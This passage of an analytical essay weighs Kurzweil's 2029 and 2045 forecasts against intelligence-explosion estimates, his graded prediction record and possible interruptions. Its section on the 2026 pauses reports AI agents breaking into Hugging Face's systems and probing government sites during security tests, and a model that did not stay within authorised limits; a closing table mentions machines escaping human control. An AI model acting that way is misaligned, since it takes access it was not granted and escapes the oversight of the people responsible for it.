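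They then compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had little proven benefit for programmers when it came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Even if this self-reported figure were right, productivity would have risen only 9% per point, so the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

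The conclusion is sensitive to r. If r is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls to about 8% and the fourfold gain would pass it. Cunningham and colleagues think that gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the benefit per point has been increasing. If so, an average since early 2025 understates the current benefit per point.

The futurist Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion in September, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each advance brings a smaller speed-up, further progress needs exponentially more money and computing, and no sign of acceleration had yet appeared.

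METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided new evidence on the last of these in November. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

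METR drew these conclusions independently, but from Anthropic's data. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

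The estimated acceleration also depends on the method. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports concerns that the scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

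METR's finding weakens Naam's claim that nothing was accelerating, but it doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues. AI can double the pace of research without making the loop self-sustaining, as in the burst described earlier. To tell such a burst from a self-sustaining loop, researchers would have to see whether the pace kept rising when the number of people and chips stayed the same.

The feedback loop may be stronger, judging by informal polls of Anthropic employees. Those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. If research effort really doubled, the increase would exceed the 15% threshold as long as the new model scored less than five points higher. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and finishing one part of a project faster doesn't speed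 up the whole company by as much. Anthropic's researchers also still used AI mainly as an assistant.

### The case for strong AI without a runaway

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and so needs unusually good evidence. He doubts it partly because good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back the rest of a process, and physical resources run out. He adds that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things that produce it. For example, exponential growth in computing brought only steady gains in the ratings of chess programs.

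CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, published a mathematical version of the chess argument. If a machine's rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly.

One reply to this objection is that scores and ratings don't measure how useful an improvement is. The Epoch index also rises in a roughly straight line as computation grows exponentially, but each point could still bring a large percentage increase in research effort. Thorstad's other objections are harder to answer in general, because they depend on the size of β and on which tasks AI can take over. He is right that supporters of the hypothesis have to provide those numbers. The 2026 estimates are an attempt to do so, and some are above the threshold while others are below it.

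Charles Jones, who published the growth model, emphasises "weak links" in recent work on AI. When a product needs many different tasks, the slowest ones determine how quickly people can make it. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI did 90% of the work a thousand times as fast, the whole job would go only about ten times as fast. Jones leaves open the possibility that growth could accelerate, because AI may take over the remaining tasks as well. Davidson and three co-authors, whose work Chan and colleagues cite, found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. Nobody yet has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

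*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why it matters whether AI software becomes more efficient or more capable. More efficient software lets a company run more artificial researchers, but people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. More capable software reduces the number of those tasks. An AI that became a thousand times cheaper to run but no more capable would soon be limited by the tasks it couldn't do.

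The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in the whole economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first published in 2015. He reasoned that if computers could replace other inputs easily enough to cause runaway growth, productivity growth should already be speeding up and the owners of capital should be receiving a rising share of income. In most of his tests, he found no sign that a singularity was approaching. Capital's share was rising, but too slowly to bring on a singularity for many decades.

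Nordhaus's data predate modern language models, but newer figures still show little effect on the wider economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. However, an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies well before it appeared in national statistics, so Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting an economic transformation than at giving early warning of one.

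The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) why the economy may respond slowly. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, and the last depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them.

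AI companies can avoid much of this delay by using each new model in their own research almost immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere would not stop that loop, although it would limit the income that pays for chips. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a stronger case against a sudden transformation of society than against rapid progress in AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress might accelerate in programming and mathematics but be much slower in work that is hard to check.

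The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from almost useless to excellent within a few years. According to Noahpinion, he argues that both fields reward persistence and have many easy discoveries left to make. The comparison is reasonable for improving algorithms, which computers can often test automatically. It is weaker for experiments that need a large share of a company's chips, since checking a proof doesn't require training a model.

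### Why the merger would speed up less

An AI can't do all the work on nanobots and brain implants by thinking. Someone has to make each device, test it in the laboratory, build equipment to produce it and run the long trials in people. Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously, but they accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate other technologies, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

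The feedback is also weaker for nanobots than for AI, because a better nanobot doesn't help to design the next one, whereas a better AI model can start work on its successor at once. AI would greatly increase the research effort on nanobots without making the field self-improving. If computer work took up 40% of the time needed to develop an implant, an AI that did that work instantly would make development only 1.7 times as fast.

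AI could also shorten the rest, for example by running automated laboratories around the clock. Chan and colleagues say an explosion might bring forward technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing. They suggest, more speculatively, that AI could speed up work on brain–computer interfaces.

Even if AI software improves at a runaway pace, checking for long-term harm would still take years, which leaves little room for delay if the merger is to happen by 2045. If an AI finished a sound design for brain nanobots in 2030, a five-year trial in a few patients followed by a ten-year study in healthy people would last until 2045, with no time left to correct a serious fault.

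## Whether the dates can be trusted

Kurzweil's schedule leaves so little time to spare before 2045 that a delay of a few years anywhere in it would push the merger past his date. His earlier forecasts give some idea of how far off his dates tend to be. Events can also interrupt progress that a forecaster judged correctly, and in 2026 the leading AI companies began interrupting their own progress.

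### How Kurzweil grades himself

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of its forecasts for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book had made 108 predictions for that year. The science journalist John Rennie reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that Kurzweil counted 89 as entirely correct and expected 13 more to come true within a few years, which together make a success rate of 94%.

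By October Kurzweil had recounted and found 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, a figure he was still quoting in an interview with Fortune (2017). When asked there for a prediction he had got wrong, he named self-driving cars.

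Kurzweil interprets his own predictions generously. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct partly because people carry smartphones in their pockets. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He defended a forecast that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, although, according to a market survey Rennie cites, they were expected to make up only about 6% of non-memory chips by 2015.

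Most of the predictions Kurzweil counts as "essentially correct" came true late. He expected a supercomputer to perform 20 thousand trillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. He defends the category with a scene from his own film, in which a program fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He would lose his bet on 2029, but he thinks his vision of the future would still have been right. That is a fair answer to someone who says machines will never pass, but it doesn't show whether his dates are reliable.

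### What independent judges found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised gradings by people other than Kurzweil. He divided the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order. They marked each statement true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they couldn't decide. They could accept anything that had come true by 2011, but they had to consider whether the statement would have been useful to someone planning in 1999. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports the results.

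A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, scored the statements more harshly, according to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Its members did not assess them in random order, so their scores are less reliable. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the assessment with 34 volunteers for Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* (2020) gives their scores.

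| Grading | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% correct or essentially correct | 2% wrong, 12% partially correct | None |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% | About 13% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

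The volunteers' percentages are shares of all the marks they gave (531 for the 2009 predictions and 3,078 for the 2019 ones), not of the predictions themselves. Averaging the marks for each 2019 statement instead gives only three plainly true statements out of 105, and 32 plainly false ones.

Being generous about dates explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for himself and the volunteers' score for him. His own score would still be 78% without the 12 late predictions, and the volunteers also allowed two extra years. The undecided marks don't explain the gap either, since counting them all as correct would raise the volunteers' score for 2009 only to about 54%. Most of the difference must come from how people read words such as "common", what they know about the technology, and how they divide the text into predictions.

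Dividing the text into separate statements can raise or lower a score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel in 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil half marks for a forecast whose only interesting part had failed. Elsewhere, a single wrong assumption makes several statements false because they all depend on it.

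Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive for forecasts that were often quite specific. That verdict is reasonable but hard to check, because nobody asked other people in 1999 to make comparable forecasts. Some of the successful forecasts were also easy to make. The best-scoring prediction for 2019 was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

They think less well of his self-assessment. A forecaster who marks nearly everything correct learns little from his mistakes, so they advise relying more on Kurzweil's model of exponential trends in computing than on his personal judgement. That advice supports his general expectation of cheaper computers and more capable programs, but not any particular year.

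The results also suggest that his forecasts are less accurate the further ahead he looks. He scored 42% at ten years and 24% at twenty, though the statements and most of the judges were different. His date for the Turing test was thirty years away when he published it, and his date for the singularity was forty years away.

The right correction to Kurzweil's dates depends on the kind of error he makes. If he is usually ten years early, human-level AI would come in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, counting from the year he published each forecast, the dates become 2059 and 2085. No single correction seems to fit both forecasts. Given the language models of 2026, 2059 looks too late for human-level AI, but given the measured progress of brain implants, even 2085 looks early for a merger of brains and computers through billions of channels.

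### Which kinds of forecast go wrong

Kurzweil's claim that one process drives many technologies would be more convincing if his errors were similar across fields. The published gradings don't give scores by field, but individual forecasts suggest a pattern.

| Field | Forecast from 1999 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Neural networks in wide use by 2019 | Correct |
| Software | Telephones that translate speech in common use by 2009 | First popular apps in late 2009, good ones several years later |
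| Computer hardware | Chips commonly made of carbon nanotubes by 2019 | Chips are still silicon |
| Virtual reality | A convincing artificial sense of touch, widely available by 2019 | Wrong |
| Medicine | Life expectancy above 100 by 2019 | About 79 in the United States |
| Transport | Cars that drive themselves on intelligent roads by 2009 | First driverless taxis open to the public around 2020, without intelligent roads |

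A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who had graded some of the earlier forecasts reached a similar view in 2020. He thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. Several software forecasts for 2019, including usable machine translation, had come true only in the few years before the deadline. In the 2019 grading, the five statements that every judge marked false were all about virtual reality.

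Examples like these can't replace a count, since anyone can choose them to fit a theory. But they fit the progress on the six conditions, where software is close to Kurzweil's schedule and brain science and nanobots are far behind.

Kurzweil's forecasts also seem weak on social adoption. He expected that by 2009 software would do most of the teaching in schools, while teachers looked after pupils' motivation and well-being. Rennie points out that schools in 2010 looked nothing like this. Much of the equipment for it existed, but parents, teachers and governments had not chosen to use it that way.

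In his 2010 review, Kurzweil says that the law of accelerating returns applies only to information technologies, among which he includes computing, the internet and the understanding of the genome and the brain. He could therefore argue that roads and schools are outside its scope. But a working nanobot is a physical machine that has to survive in blood, and a patient has to agree to receive it. Either the law doesn't cover such things, and so gives no reason to expect the merger on schedule, or it does, and his record in medicine and hardware counts against it. His date for human-level AI, which depends mostly on software, therefore deserves more trust than his date for the singularity.

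### Whether forecasters choose dates they will live to see

Another reason to distrust the dates is that forecasters may want to live to see their predictions come true. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Most of the predicted dates fell around the time the forecaster would turn seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine generalized this pattern, proposing that people tend to place hopeful forecasts about technology at the latest date they can still expect to be alive. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

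The law fits Kurzweil fairly well. He was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He has co-written two books on staying healthy, and he hopes to live long enough for medicine to extend his life indefinitely.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made between 1950 and 2012, and found no evidence that forecasters in general place its arrival near the end of their own expected lifetimes. But more than a third of the predictions placed it 15 to 25 years after they were made, which is soon enough to matter but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. Kurzweil has avoided that habit, since he chose dates thirty and forty years ahead and has kept them as they came closer.

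The study doesn't quite refute Maes's observation, because it tested predictions of AI, while she had collected predictions of mind uploading, for which the wish to survive is a more obvious motive. Either way, a forecaster's hopes are a reason to check his arguments, but they aren't evidence that the arguments are wrong.

More seriously, the forecasts disagreed widely. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Armstrong and colleagues explain this partly by distinguishing "grind", which can be done with enough money and work, from "insight", which needs an idea nobody has had. People can predict fairly well how long grind will take. On this view, hardware was easier for Kurzweil to forecast, while a date for understanding the brain was never much more than a guess.

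### Wars, slumps and regulation

Kurzweil doesn't expect outside events to move his dates much. He wrote in 2010 that the price-performance of computing had improved smoothly for 110 years, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The recession of 2007–09 supports his view. It contradicted his forecast of continuous American economic growth until 2019, but computers kept getting cheaper.

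The long record offers only limited reassurance. Kurzweil's chart of the twentieth century contains forty-nine machines, about one every two years, so a halt of a year or two might not show. The Second World War also helped computing, because governments paid for some of the first electronic machines, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a war that destroyed the factories a mature industry depends on.

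Armstrong and colleagues tested the law of accelerating returns by asking whether it would have survived small changes in history. They think the broad form of the law, which covers the evolution of life as well as technology, would not have, because a different meteor impact or a worse Black Death could have shifted the timeline enormously. They found Moore's law much more robust, with few ways to break it as long as technological civilisation endured. They note that it may depend on a free market, because Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. A government can thus hold back its own country for decades while progress continues elsewhere.

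In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answers the "criticism from government regulation" by arguing that restrictions have had little measurable effect on the overall pace of technology. When the United States limited funding for embryonic stem cell research, for example, scientists looked for other methods and other countries continued the work. He thinks the economic rewards of progress are so large that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop it.

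This works better for technologies that are cheap and easy to move. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, American regulators approved no new reactor until 2012. High costs contributed, but so did fear and regulation. France and other countries kept building reactors, as Kurzweil would expect. But reactors are large, expensive and easy to inspect, and so are the data centres that train the leading AI models.

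### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in similar tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

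OpenAI paused again in September. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

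In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation to gain "an extra year or two". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development of the most advanced AI needed pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

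The US government has so far resisted a slowdown. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He and six technology companies signed an accord that month covering internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The summer's pauses had not visibly slowed Anthropic by the autumn, when METR found that the company's progress had sped up.

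These events support Kurzweil on the size of the delay. A company that stops one kind of training for two weeks loses at most two weeks, and its researchers can work on something else. Even if every company followed Amodei's plan, human-level AI would arrive in 2030 or 2031 instead of 2029, and the merger would probably be delayed too.

The 2026 stoppages were also a kind of interruption that Kurzweil's history doesn't contain. Wars and depressions began for reasons unrelated to computing, but the companies stopped because their own systems had become capable enough to cause harm. More capable models could give them reasons to stop more often and for longer. A serious accident might also persuade governments to impose the limits they now reject.

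Such limits would get harder to maintain over time, because AI of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. A model that only a giant data centre could train in one year may be within reach of many more groups a few years later. Restrictions on the merger would be easier to enforce, because regulators already decide which implants surgeons may use and could keep nanobots out of healthy people's brains without a new law.

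### The chip plants in Taiwan

Computing depends heavily on Taiwan, where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has its most important plants. TSMC makes Nvidia's leading AI chips and most of the world's other advanced processors. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a war over it is one of the derailments Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for.

If the plants were lost, the chips already in data centres would keep running and programmers could still improve their software, but the supply of new chips would collapse. If total computing power in use would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, then after three years without new chips the world would have about a sixteenth of the computing power it would have had with them.

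Replacing the plants would take years. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel have plants elsewhere, so manufacturers would not start from nothing. They would still need experienced engineers and more machines for printing the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. A delay of three to ten years seems plausible if the war ended without destroying much else.

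### Months, decades or never

The delays below are rough judgements, and they assume that each interruption happens on its own.

| Interruption | Likely delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses training | Weeks or months | Other companies continue |
| All leading companies slow down together | One or two years | This is the amount of time Amodei hopes to gain |
| Investors stop paying for data centres | One to five years | The chips, methods and researchers remain |
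| War closes Taiwan's chip plants | Three to ten years | Manufacturers have to replace factories and skills |
| Governments ban frontier training worldwide | Decades, if the ban holds | A ban can outlast the people who imposed it |
| Regulators refuse nanobots for healthy people | Decades for the merger, little for AI | AI doesn't need the implants |
| Nuclear war or a pandemic destroys much of industry | Decades or longer | Survivors would have to rebuild the supply chain |
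| People die out, or lose control to machines that won't help them merge | The trajectory ends | Nobody is left to merge, or nobody can choose to |

In the last case, a singularity in Good's sense might already have happened. Machines that had escaped human control could keep improving themselves while making Kurzweil's version impossible.

Kurzweil's later date, 2045, is much more exposed to rare disasters than 2029. Suppose, for illustration, that an event able to cause decades of delay has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one is about 3% over the three years to the end of 2029 and 17% over the nineteen years to 2045. If everything took twice as long as Kurzweil allowed, the merger would come in 2085, and the chance would rise to about 45%.
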